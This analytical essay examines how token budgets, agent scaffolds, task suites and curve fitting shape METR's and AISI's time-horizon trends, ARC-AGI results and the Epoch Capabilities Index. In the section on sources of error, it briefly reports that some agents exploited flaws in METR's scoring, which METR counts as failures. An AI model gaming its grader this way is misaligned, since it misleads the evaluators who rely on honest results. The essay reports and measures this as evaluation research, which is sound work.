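A rough calculation shows how much the difference in slope depends on the oldest models. A 7-fold increase is 2.8 doublings. At the small budget, the horizon doubles about 4 to 5.4 times a year, so a trend 60% steeper gains another 2.4 to 3.3 doublings a year. Extended backwards, the two lines meet roughly 10 to 14 months before the current frontier. At that point, 20 times as many tokens would have made no difference to the horizon. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 date from August and September 2025, so the result holds only if those models gained very little from the extra tokens. But AISI's March study found that success rates also rose substantially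 for older models, though less than for newer ones. If the oldest models' horizons gained more than the fitted lines imply, the difference in slope would be smaller.

The 14-hour horizon is also longer than any task in the suite. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more, so the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve. AISI had earlier kept its cap low partly because success rates without it were too high to calculate a horizon. It now uses a penalised logistic fit, which discourages extreme slopes and can give a finite horizon even when a model hardly ever fails, but the estimate then depends partly on the penalty. When METR removed a similar penalty from its own method, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. For Opus 4.6, METR also found that reasonable alternatives to the standard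 curve changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of two.

The frontier horizon of 2 hours estimated at 2.5 million tokens looks low, because GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt at that budget. Failures on shorter tasks could explain this, since the logistic fit is sensitive to them. The fitted trend may also run below the best model's own result.

The result may not apply outside offensive cybersecurity. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of offensive tasks, rose with both dollars and tokens spent. On BOTS v1, which tests defensive work, extra budget and tool use brought no meaningful improvement, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at a lower cost than some models that scored lower. MIRI found no consistent trend in the gain per token on other benchmarks, and on the mathematics competition AIME the gain per token fell.

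The 14-hour figure is now out of date as a measure of what the best models can do. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into a better-defended simulated network in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. This result doesn't show whether the 60% difference in slope still holds.

### When the slope stays the same

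A cap leaves the slope unchanged if it lowers every model's horizon by the same factor, or if it doesn't lower any of them. HealthBench scores plateau early, so a cap of 16,000 tokens gives almost the same trend as a cap of 10 million.

The slope can stay the same even when models benefit a lot from extra spending, provided they benefit equally. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of reasoning, compares models at different "thinking" settings on a common ability scale. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 each gained 0.62 points between the low and high settings, so the measured progress from one model to the other is the same at either setting. The settings are labels rather than fixed token counts, so this isn't quite a comparison at equal budgets. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.92 points, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model.

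The slope can depend on the budget even if the cost of reaching every horizon falls by the same factor. Suppose an old model has a horizon of 1 hour with $1 and 2 hours with $10, and further spending adds nothing. A new model reaches the same horizons for a tenth of the price. At $1 the horizon has doubled from 1 hour to 2, but at $10 it hasn't grown. Here the smaller budget gives the steeper trend, the opposite of AISI's result. A uniform fall in cost leaves the slope the same at every budget only if the horizon follows a power law in spending, because only a power law has constant elasticity.

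McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at matched budgets over a large shared range. Matching the budgets prevents them from drifting upwards, and a wide range lets testers fit the trend at two or more budgets and compare the slopes. This needn't require many new runs, because testers can apply a lower limit to completed ones. *Beyond Success Rate* describes this method as the most credible because it compares the same run with itself.

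This method assumes that agents would have worked the same way under the lower limit. METR's July note points out that an agent may choose a different strategy if it expects to work for a day rather than a week, and that nobody yet knows how large this effect is. An agent that expects 50 million tokens might spend the first 2.5 million exploring, so its score at that point would underestimate what it could do with a limit of 2.5 million. Repeating a sample of tasks after telling agents the lower limit in advance would show whether this matters.

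## How much do token limits and agent software move METR's time horizons?

METR's time horizons appear to depend much less on the token budget than AISI's do. When METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens, its 50% horizon barely changed. Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding software didn't produce longer horizons than METR's scaffolds. But these checks cover only a few models from 2025, and AISI found that later models gain more from extra tokens.

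### How METR chooses a token limit

METR aims to give each agent enough tokens for its performance to plateau. Staff first try a new model on a small set of development tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. METR says they then start six independent runs on each task in a larger test set, with limits on tokens and time. After roughly 1,000 runs, they check whether the agent had enough tokens.

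METR has raised its token limit considerably. It first allowed 2 million tokens per attempt because agents at the time seemed to plateau well before that, though one of its researchers later acknowledged that the figure might be out of date. When METR tested GPT-5 in August 2025, its evaluators thought the model might have done better with a larger budget. In November 2025, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens, which it described as its highest budget up to then. In a February 2026 test of scaffolds, GPT-5 had 16 million tokens and Claude Opus 4.5 had 8 million.

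Not all of this increase let agents work for longer. OpenAI's interface for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max couldn't return several answers to one request, so METR's scaffold used more tokens for each action. If a scaffold generates six proposals from a 50,000-token record, a single request for all six uses 50,000 input tokens, but six separate requests use 300,000. An agent with 32 million tokens may therefore get no more steps than one with 16 million.

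If AISI's elasticity of 0.65 held from 2 million to 32 million tokens, the larger budget would make horizons six times as long. METR's data for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max show no effect of that size at the upper end. The model generally used its tokens productively, but it gained only modestly beyond 5 million per attempt.

### Plotting the horizon against tokens used

METR checks its token limits mainly by plotting an agent's time horizon against the number of tokens used. To find the horizon at, say, 4 million tokens, METR counts every run that hadn't finished by then as a failure and fits the usual logistic curve to the results. It repeats this for other token counts up to the limit, where the plotted horizon equals the reported one. If the plotted horizon levels off well before the limit, more tokens would probably not have helped.

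Some of these curves jump just before the token limit. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts with a limit of 8 million tokens each. By 4 million tokens, 40 attempts have succeeded, and by 7.5 million, 42 have. Another 12 succeed in the last half million. METR reminds agents to submit when they have nearly run out of tokens, so a jump like this means many runs were still going when the reminder came.

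The effect of a larger budget on those runs would depend on why they were still going. Some agents may have had a working solution long before and kept polishing it, in which case a higher limit would only make the jump appear at a higher token count. Others may have submitted half-finished work that happened to pass, while similar runs failed for lack of time. The jump shows that the limit affected the agents' behaviour, but only a second test with more tokens can show whether the limit lowered the horizon.

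The left part of the curve is also too low. A run counts as a success only after the agent submits, and an agent with a limit of 4 million tokens would have received its reminder much earlier. It might then have submitted a solution that the agent with 8 million tokens was still checking. The plot therefore tends to exaggerate how much the horizon depends on the budget, so a flat curve is stronger evidence than a rising one.

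METR concluded from the plot that more tokens were unlikely to help GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The plateau doesn't seem to be due to a shortage of hard tasks in the test suite. METR calculated that an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent on each task would have a horizon of about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The 10-hour figure is too high for any real agent because it combines the luckiest results, but it shows that the suite could still have measured an improvement.

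### Does better agent software give longer horizons?

METR takes most of its measurements with two scaffolds, Triframe and a simple loop called ReAct. Software engineers more often use Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which each company has optimized for its own models. If the same model performed much better in these products, METR's time horizons would be too short.

In February 2026, METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with its earlier measurements of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. METR added messages telling each agent how many tokens it had left. After the runs, it checked for technical faults and cheating, and corrected some scores where the grading code had rejected right answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.

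METR compared the scaffolds using bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the results in which some tasks appear several times and others not at all. For each sample, it recalculated the time horizon under each scaffold and noted which was longer. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, about what chance would produce. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which suggests that Codex was somewhat worse than Triframe for GPT-5, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

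These percentages show how often one scaffold came out ahead, not by how much. METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and METR wrote in a January 2026 note that those for comparisons between models are only a bit smaller. The test could therefore have missed a difference of perhaps 20% or 30%, but it is good evidence that commercial scaffolds would not double or triple the horizon.

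The plot for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code was still rising near the limit of 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million. The preliminary horizon barely changed, whereas an elasticity of 0.65 would have made it about two and a half times as long. So at least for this model and scaffold, the rising curve did not mean that the 8-million-token limit was substantially lowering the measured horizon.

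Some of the transcripts suggest that the commercial products had no advantage because their users normally check on the agent and correct it, which nobody does in METR's tests. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its run by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. A larger token budget doesn't help when an agent submits a poor answer before using up the budget it has.

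METR's wrappers for both products were also rough, and the tester thought prompting the agents not to give up early might bring moderate gains. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that may suit the Codex scaffold better, might have done better than the ordinary GPT-5, though the tester doubted it would double the horizon.

Scaffolds can still matter on METR's tasks, despite the result of this test. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an estimated horizon of less than an hour in Codex, about a third of its horizon in METR's main scaffold. METR couldn't use exactly the same tasks for both, but the difference in tasks is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Preliminary results also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. METR can choose the better scaffold for each model during development, so its published horizons include some of the gain from a good scaffold.

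Even small changes in agent software can affect measured time horizons. In January 2026, METR moved its tests from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, which AISI developed. METR compared the two on the original tasks and found that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria. It took this as reasonable evidence that both models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. o3's time horizon was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 minutes in Inspect.

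Scaffolds can have large effects on other tests. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. The first scaffold was ReAct, the second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a complete plan before it could use any tools. Five models attempted each question three times with each scaffold.

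The largest gap was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, while GPT-5.5 varied by only 4 to 6 points. On the harder questions, Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds than Anthropic's smaller models did, contrary to Starace's prediction that the most capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the plan-first scaffold was both the most accurate combination on the harder questions and the cheapest.

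The 28-point gap is uncertain. It excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. The ReAct agents also had different web tools from the others, and half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty level were incomplete. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning modes. A separate planning step probably helps more when a model can't reason at length before it acts, so these gaps may be larger than they would be in METR's tests.

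Such differences in success rate can be roughly converted into differences in time horizon. Suppose a better scaffold raises an agent's success rate at some task length from 36% to 64%, and the improvement is equally large at every length on the logistic scale. With the slope of 0.86 from the first section's example, the agent's 50% horizon becomes 3.8 times as long. Under the same assumptions, a gain from 47% to 53% lengthens the horizon by about a third. METR could easily miss an effect as small as GPT-5.5's, but not one as large as Opus 4.7's.

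Starace also cites a study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a software benchmark, with little effort to improve its performance and 62.2% with much more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an older model, but Starace's results are a good reason not to assume that newer models are free of the problem. Another study Starace cites covers 33 scaffolds and found that scores shifted with the scaffold while the ranking of models stayed fairly stable. A stable ranking helps people who want to know which model is best, but it is less useful to a forecaster, who needs to know how far apart the models are.

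### Why did AISI find a much larger effect?

AISI's frontier horizon became seven times as long when the token budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million, while METR's horizon for Opus 4.5 barely changed between 8 million and 32 million. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the tests differed in at least four ways.

The starting budget probably explains a large part of the difference between METR's and AISI's results. METR saw only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens, so its tests began after most of the gain had happened, while AISI's began before that point. Lyptus Research's result fits this explanation, because most of GPT-5.3 Codex's 3.4-fold gain came between 2 million and 10 million tokens. If this were the whole explanation, AISI's horizons would also stop rising at around 5 to 10 million tokens. However, AISI and Irregular found that some cyber tasks became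 solvable only between 10 million and 50 million tokens.

METR and AISI also tested different models. METR's published checks cover GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.5, all released between August and November 2025. AISI says extra budget rarely changed results until late 2025, so it might have expected METR's result for most of these models. AISI's comparison also includes GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which can make better use of a long run, so a plateau found for Opus 4.5 may not apply to them.

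Persistence may also help more on AISI's tasks than on METR's. An agent looking for a security weakness can try many approaches and usually gets immediate confirmation when one works. METR's suite includes some cybersecurity tasks, but also software and machine learning tasks in which an agent may submit a wrong answer without detecting the error.

The difference in reliability level is a less convincing explanation. METR's check used 50% horizons and AISI's comparison used 80% horizons. An agent's 80% horizon falls on shorter tasks, which need fewer tokens, so it should normally depend less on the budget, but AISI found the opposite. Lyptus also found a large effect on a 50% horizon, so the choice of 80% can't be the main reason.

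METR warns that direct comparisons of token use can be misleading, even between models it tested itself, because scaffolds and interfaces differ.

A tester could separate these explanations by running the same models on AISI's and METR's tasks with one scaffold. Opus 4.5 and a model from late 2026 would be a good pair, with limits of 2.5, 10 and 50 million tokens. If only the newer model does better at the highest limit, and it does so on both sets of tasks, the models explain the difference. If both models do better on AISI's tasks and neither does on METR's, the tasks explain it. The tester should report 50% and 80% horizons from the same runs and count how many failed runs reached the token limit. METR could do part of this with its existing data by calculating separate curves for its cybersecurity and software tasks.

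Until someone does this, METR's 2025 checks are good evidence that its limits didn't greatly lower the horizons of the models it checked, but weak evidence about models from late 2026.

### Is the budget the largest source of error?

Several other choices change a single time horizon about as much as the token budget does in METR's tests, and some change it more. Fewer of them have much effect on the slope of the trend.

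METR's new task suite, introduced in January 2026, is the clearest example of a change that moved its time horizons. Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, up from 170, and the number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, or about 26% more doublings a year. The trend became steeper because the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR believes the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. This ordinary revision of the tasks had almost half as large an effect as AISI's 20-fold larger budget, which made AISI's own trend 60% steeper.

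The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is a weak test because METR kept the old horizons for models from before 2023 instead of re-estimating them.

Estimates of how long tasks take humans are another large source of error. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are likely to include many overestimates, which makes the best models look better than they are. One correction for this would lower the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere between 0% and 60%. The correction hardly changes the horizons of models from before Opus 4.5, so this error could make recent progress look too fast.

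*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects the trend. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide horizons by 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because these changes affect old and new models about equally.

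The slope could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the recorded times would then be too short for hard tasks compared with easy ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR. The longest tasks are a particular concern because METR has human times for only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more. Errors in the times for the other 26 would affect the time horizons of recent models much more than those of older ones.

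Time horizons also depend on how METR scores cheating. It counts a run as a failure if the agent clearly exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. If those runs had counted as successes, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon would have been 3 hours 50 minutes instead of 2 hours 42 minutes. Removing seven faulty tasks would have raised the 2 hours 42 minutes by 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes, but GPT-5's horizon would have risen by the same percentage, so the ratio between the two wouldn't have changed.

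| Change | Effect on 50% horizons | Effect on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens (AISI, 80% horizon) | 7 times as long at the frontier | 60% steeper |
| Budget from 8 to 32 million tokens (METR, Opus 4.5) | almost none | untested |
| New task suite | from −57% to +55% | 26% steeper since 2023 |
| Removing the penalty from the curve fit | up to −20% for recent models | slightly less steep |
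| Other reasonable curves | up to −35% for recent models | probably less steep |
| Leaving out public tasks | −40% for Opus 4.6, usually 5–10% either way | depends on the latest models |
| Counting failed human attempts | +28% to +47% | doubling time changes by less than 10% |
| Counting cheating as success | +42% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | depends on which models cheat more |

*Figures from AISI, METR and ErnestScribbler. The percentages for the new task suite, cheating and the "26% steeper" trend come from simple division of the published values or from METR's own comparison.*

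A few tasks can strongly affect a leading model's time horizon. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40% when the public tasks were excluded, mainly because the model had done very well on four tasks from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on those four tasks.

Re-analyses also support a simpler curve, with one slope shared by all agents. In Nguyen and Fithian's study of METR's 228 tasks, a shared slope predicted new results better than a separate slope for each agent on 11 of 12 measures, and METR's March comparison also favoured it. METR's figures imply that a shared slope would reduce Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to a little over 8. A shared slope would also prevent the odd result in the previous section's example, where a token cap raised an agent's 80% horizon.

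Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute ones, so within that range a small rise in an agent's success rate can greatly lengthen its horizon. A slightly larger budget could therefore have a considerable effect on the horizon of a model from 2024, even if the model solved only a few more tasks.

### The November 2026 update

By early 2026, the best models were solving so much of METR's task suite that it was becoming hard to measure the effect of anything that improved them. Cotra reports that the suite contained 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, and from May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite could hardly have shown the difference if a larger token budget had raised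 a model's horizon from 20 hours to 60.

Kinniment and colleagues published a new version of the time-horizon trend on November 20, 2026. They added tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing an article in The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

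A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is shorter than the 131 days Time Horizon 1.1 gave for the period since 2023 but longer than the 89 days it gave for the period since 2024. The tasks have changed again, as have the models, so the new figure alone doesn't show that progress has sped up or slowed down. It does make a slowdown to the old seven-month pace look unlikely.

The token limit matters more on these longer tasks. If a one-hour task needs 1 million tokens, AISI's power law implies that a task of one working week needs 13 to 40 million, even for the successes that use the fewest tokens. A limit of 32 million, generous for the tasks of 2025, could interrupt many week-long runs. To keep measuring agents at their plateau, METR would have to raise its limits as its tasks get longer, and the trend in time horizons would then partly reflect growing token budgets.

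More tokens may help less on the open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent that writes code can spend extra tokens running tests and fixing what fails, but it has no comparable way to check whether an evaluation is worth running. A steep trend on tasks with checkable answers is therefore a poor predictor of how much a larger token budget would improve open-ended work.

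## How much of the rise in benchmark records comes from higher spending?

Higher spending probably explains most of the jump in scores in late 2024 and early 2025, when developers first trained models to reason at length. It seems to explain a much smaller share of the progress between later reasoning models.

Benchmark records are hard to interpret because each one comes from a different model, run at whatever effort setting its maker or tester chose. An effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers, either through a label such as "high" or through a maximum number of thinking tokens. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, for example, gives GPT-5 an overall rating of 150 at "high" effort and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released four months later, a rating of 152 at "xhigh". The two extra points could come from a better model, the higher setting or both. To separate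 the two effects, a forecaster needs scores for the same model at several settings.

### Ord's split

Toby Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) estimates both parts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early reasoning model. Anthropic trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct answers. Ord compared it with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed Anthropic had used as the starting point.

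Ord plotted the newer model's scores at different thinking budgets against the number of tokens it generated. With tokens on a logarithmic scale, the points lay close to a straight line. Ord then extended the line to the older model's token count and measured how far the older model's score fell below it. That gap is the gain from training at the same token count, and the rest of the improvement comes from generating more tokens.

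| Benchmark | Gain from training (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 (mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

*Figures from Ord.*

On MATH Level 5, the longer reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens. Users pay for those tokens with every question, whereas the developer pays for training once.

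The exact shares are less certain than they appear in the table. Even with thinking turned off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about twice as many tokens as the older model, so Ord extended the line beyond the data to compare them at the same length. A 28-point gain from 30 times as many tokens is about 19 points per tenfold increase, or nearly 6 points per doubling, which is as much as the whole estimated gain from training. A straight line also can't continue to 0% or 100%. Ord also tried S-shaped curves, and longer reasoning still contributed substantially more than training.

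Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, suggested that training and longer reasoning each contributed about half of the improvement. It counted all the improvement up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off as training. Ord, using the same data, counts part of that as spending, because the model was already writing more even with thinking off.

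Ho and Berg point out that the share also depends on how long the model reasons. On Ord's line for MATH Level 5, using three times as many tokens would add 9 points to the 6 from training, so longer reasoning would account for 60% of the gain. With 30 times as many tokens, it would account for 82%.

### Training makes longer reasoning useful

Ord measured the value of extra tokens on the trained model only. The older model might have gained far less from them, because nobody had trained it to reason at length. Suppose that 30 times as many tokens would have added only 8 points to its MATH Level 5 score. That figure is invented, but it shows how the total would then divide:

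34 points = 6 from training alone + 8 from spending alone + 20 that need both

Ord's method attributes the 20 shared points to spending. As with the growth of a time horizon, the split depends on the order. If the extra tokens had come before the training, spending's share would have been 24% instead of 82%.

The shared part is probably large. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs puzzle benchmarks for AI, argues in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that no amount of extra computing would have let GPT-4 match the results of o3, another early reasoning model from OpenAI. ARC Prize didn't test this directly, but AISI's results also suggest that older models stop benefiting from extra tokens sooner.

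Ord's figures are still the right ones for a forecaster who wants to know how much scores would have risen on an unchanged budget, which is 4 to 9 points on these three tests. The figures don't show that developers could have reached the newer model's scores by spending more on the older model, and Ord doesn't claim this. The essay describes training as teaching the model to use longer reasoning productively.

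Some critics accept Ord's arithmetic but dispute the conclusions drawn from it. One reader, commenting on a forum copy of his essay *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, rejects its premise that pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, has stalled. The reader estimates that training compute grew only about 10-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, compared with about 100-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so people should have expected a smaller improvement. If larger pre-training runs resume, models could keep improving without longer reasoning, and the split between training and inference gains in early 2025 would be a poor guide to later progress.

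Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that a gain should count as inference scaling only if the AI's cost rises relative to what a human would charge for the same work. This distinction makes little difference to Ord's split, because both models answered the same questions. It matters much more for time horizons, since longer tasks also cost more when people do them.

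Developers can also collect correct solutions from expensive runs and train the next model on them. That model may then need fewer tokens to solve similar problems, so a gain that first came from higher spending can later come from a better model.

Ord considers comparing successive generations of reasoning models more important, but found that outsiders lacked the data to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. A forecaster can still ask the simpler question of how much scores rose at the same cost, whatever the reason.

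### ARC-AGI scores and their costs

ARC Prize's benchmarks help answer this question because the foundation often publishes a result's cost next to its score. In ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 on ARC-AGI-1. The model scored 75.7% with 6 samples per task, at about $26 per task, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, at about $4,560 per task. The extra 11.8 points took about 172 times as much computing, or roughly 5 points per tenfold increase. The public leaderboard had a $10,000 limit, so the record was 75.7% under its rules and 87.5% without the limit. The dollar figures are estimates that ARC Prize later recalculated using the price of o3-pro. The preview also differed from the o3 that OpenAI released.

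By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 88.0% on the same benchmark at its low setting, for $0.67 per task, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The o3 preview cost about 6,800 times as much per task and scored 87.5%. Opus 4.8's "max" setting raised its score only to 92.5%, for $2.33 per task.

ARC-AGI-2 is better for measuring recent progress, since scores on it started much lower.

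| System | Date | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro, high effort | mid-2025 | 4.9% | $7.55 |
| o3, high effort | mid-2025 | 6.5% | $0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4, 16,000 thinking tokens | mid-2025 | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| Best competition entry | November 2025 | 24% | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | May 2026 | 62.2% | $1.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, medium effort | May 2026 | 71.7% | $2.39 |
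| Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | May 2026 | 72.1% | $2.74 |

*Figures from ARC Prize. The competition used a different set of hidden tasks.*

Comparing Claude Opus 4 with Opus 4.8 gives a rough split between the effects of better models and higher spending. Interpolating between Opus 4.8's low and medium settings gives an estimated score of about 66% at Opus 4's cost of $1.93 per task. That is about 57 points higher than Opus 4's score, out of a total gain of 63.5 points between Opus 4 and Opus 4.8 at high effort. On this measure, about 90% of the gain required no extra spending per task, which is almost the reverse of Ord's result.

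The two estimates are compatible because they cover different periods. Ord compared a model that barely reasoned with one trained to reason at length, while both Opus models could already reason at length. The 90% figure also compares models at equal spending in dollars rather than equal token use, so lower token prices may account for part of it. Anthropic may also have prepared Opus 4.8 for puzzles of this kind, in which case the gain on ARC-AGI-2 would overstate its progress elsewhere.

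Cost and score are only loosely related in other entries. In mid-2025, o3-pro cost nine times as much as o3 and scored slightly lower. The 24% competition entry described in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) cost only 20 cents per task. The competition encourages systems built specifically for these puzzles, so this doesn't mean that a general model could have matched that score at that price.

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are now close to saturation. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, from November 2026, at 98.5% on the first and 95.8% on the second. On ARC-AGI-3, where an agent must work out how to play unfamiliar games without instructions, the record rose even faster, from about 1.5% in May (Opus 4.8) to 7.8% in July (GPT-5.6) and 99.95% in September (GPT-6).

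ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest version of GPT-6, at six effort settings with two scaffolds. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model selects. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

| Effort | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
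| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

*Scores and total costs of a full run, not costs per task, from ARC Prize.*

With the provider adapter, every increase in the effort setting lowered the cost. With the standard scaffold, the highest setting was the most accurate and the cheapest. This is probably because a model that thinks more before each move needs fewer moves to finish a game. A forecaster who uses the effort setting as a proxy for spending can therefore mistake a fall in spending for a rise.

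Changing the scaffold raised the best score from 62.7% to 99.9% and cut the cost by 28%. On a chart of records, that 37-point gain would look like an improvement in the model. The result with the standard scaffold is probably the fairer comparison with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, since ARC Prize did not announce that it would report both scaffolds until it published Astra's results.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index treats effort

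A single benchmark like ARC-AGI-2 covers only a narrow range of ability before models saturate it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 59 benchmarks into one scale, so it can track records over several years. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind it:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. As in METR's method, σ is the logistic function, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates C, D and α together from the published scores, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML, a machine learning benchmark with a shallower curve.

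The formula has no term for spending, so if more effort raises a model's scores, the gain counts as capability in the index. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index uses each model's highest score on each benchmark across all effort settings. A model's rating can therefore combine a mathematics score from one setting with a coding score from another, and doesn't correspond to any single budget. Using the highest score also slightly favours models that testers have run at many settings, because some of those scores will be high by luck.

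This rule makes the trend steeper only if newer models gain more from their highest setting than older ones did. An older version of the index rated each setting separately, so we can check this for one series of models.

| Model | Thinking off | Up to 32,000 thinking tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 136.2 | 139.1 | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 136.3 | 140.2 | 3.9 |
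| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 138.1 | 142.5 | 4.4 |

*Ratings from Epoch AI.*

Over these seven months, the rating rose by 1.9 points with thinking off and by 3.4 points with thinking on. The thinking limit stayed the same, so the faster rise suggests that later models used their thinking tokens better, though they may also have used more of them. Turning thinking off doesn't remove all written reasoning, because a model can still work through a problem in its answer. The differences are also small compared with the uncertainty in the ratings, whose 90% intervals often span 3 to 5 points.

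More reasoning effort doesn't always raise a model's rating. AIgazine reports that GPT-5 received the same rating at medium and high effort after Epoch AI fixed a bug that had run it at medium instead of high.

OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which use more computing for each answer, set 5 of the 13 records since September 2024 in Epoch AI's frontier data. GPT-5 Pro scored 0.3 points higher than GPT-5, but the lead over the standard version grew to 1.8 points for GPT-5.2 Pro, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 Pro and 3.0 for GPT-5.5 Pro. If this pattern is real, higher spending has been making the trend steeper.

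The Pro versions have had only a small effect on the slope so far. A line through all 13 records rises by 14.2 points a year. Replacing the Pro versions with the ordinary GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lowers this to 13.2 points a year, about 7% less. Models without reasoning had improved by only about 6 points a year, so the Pro versions explain about an eighth of the increase in pace. This probably underestimates the effect of spending, because the index still uses the best setting for every other model, and the newest settings may be more expensive than the old ones.

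Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier models on three of four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests). But developers increased inference compute, expanded reinforcement learning and introduced written reasoning within the same few months, so the trends alone don't show how much each change contributed.

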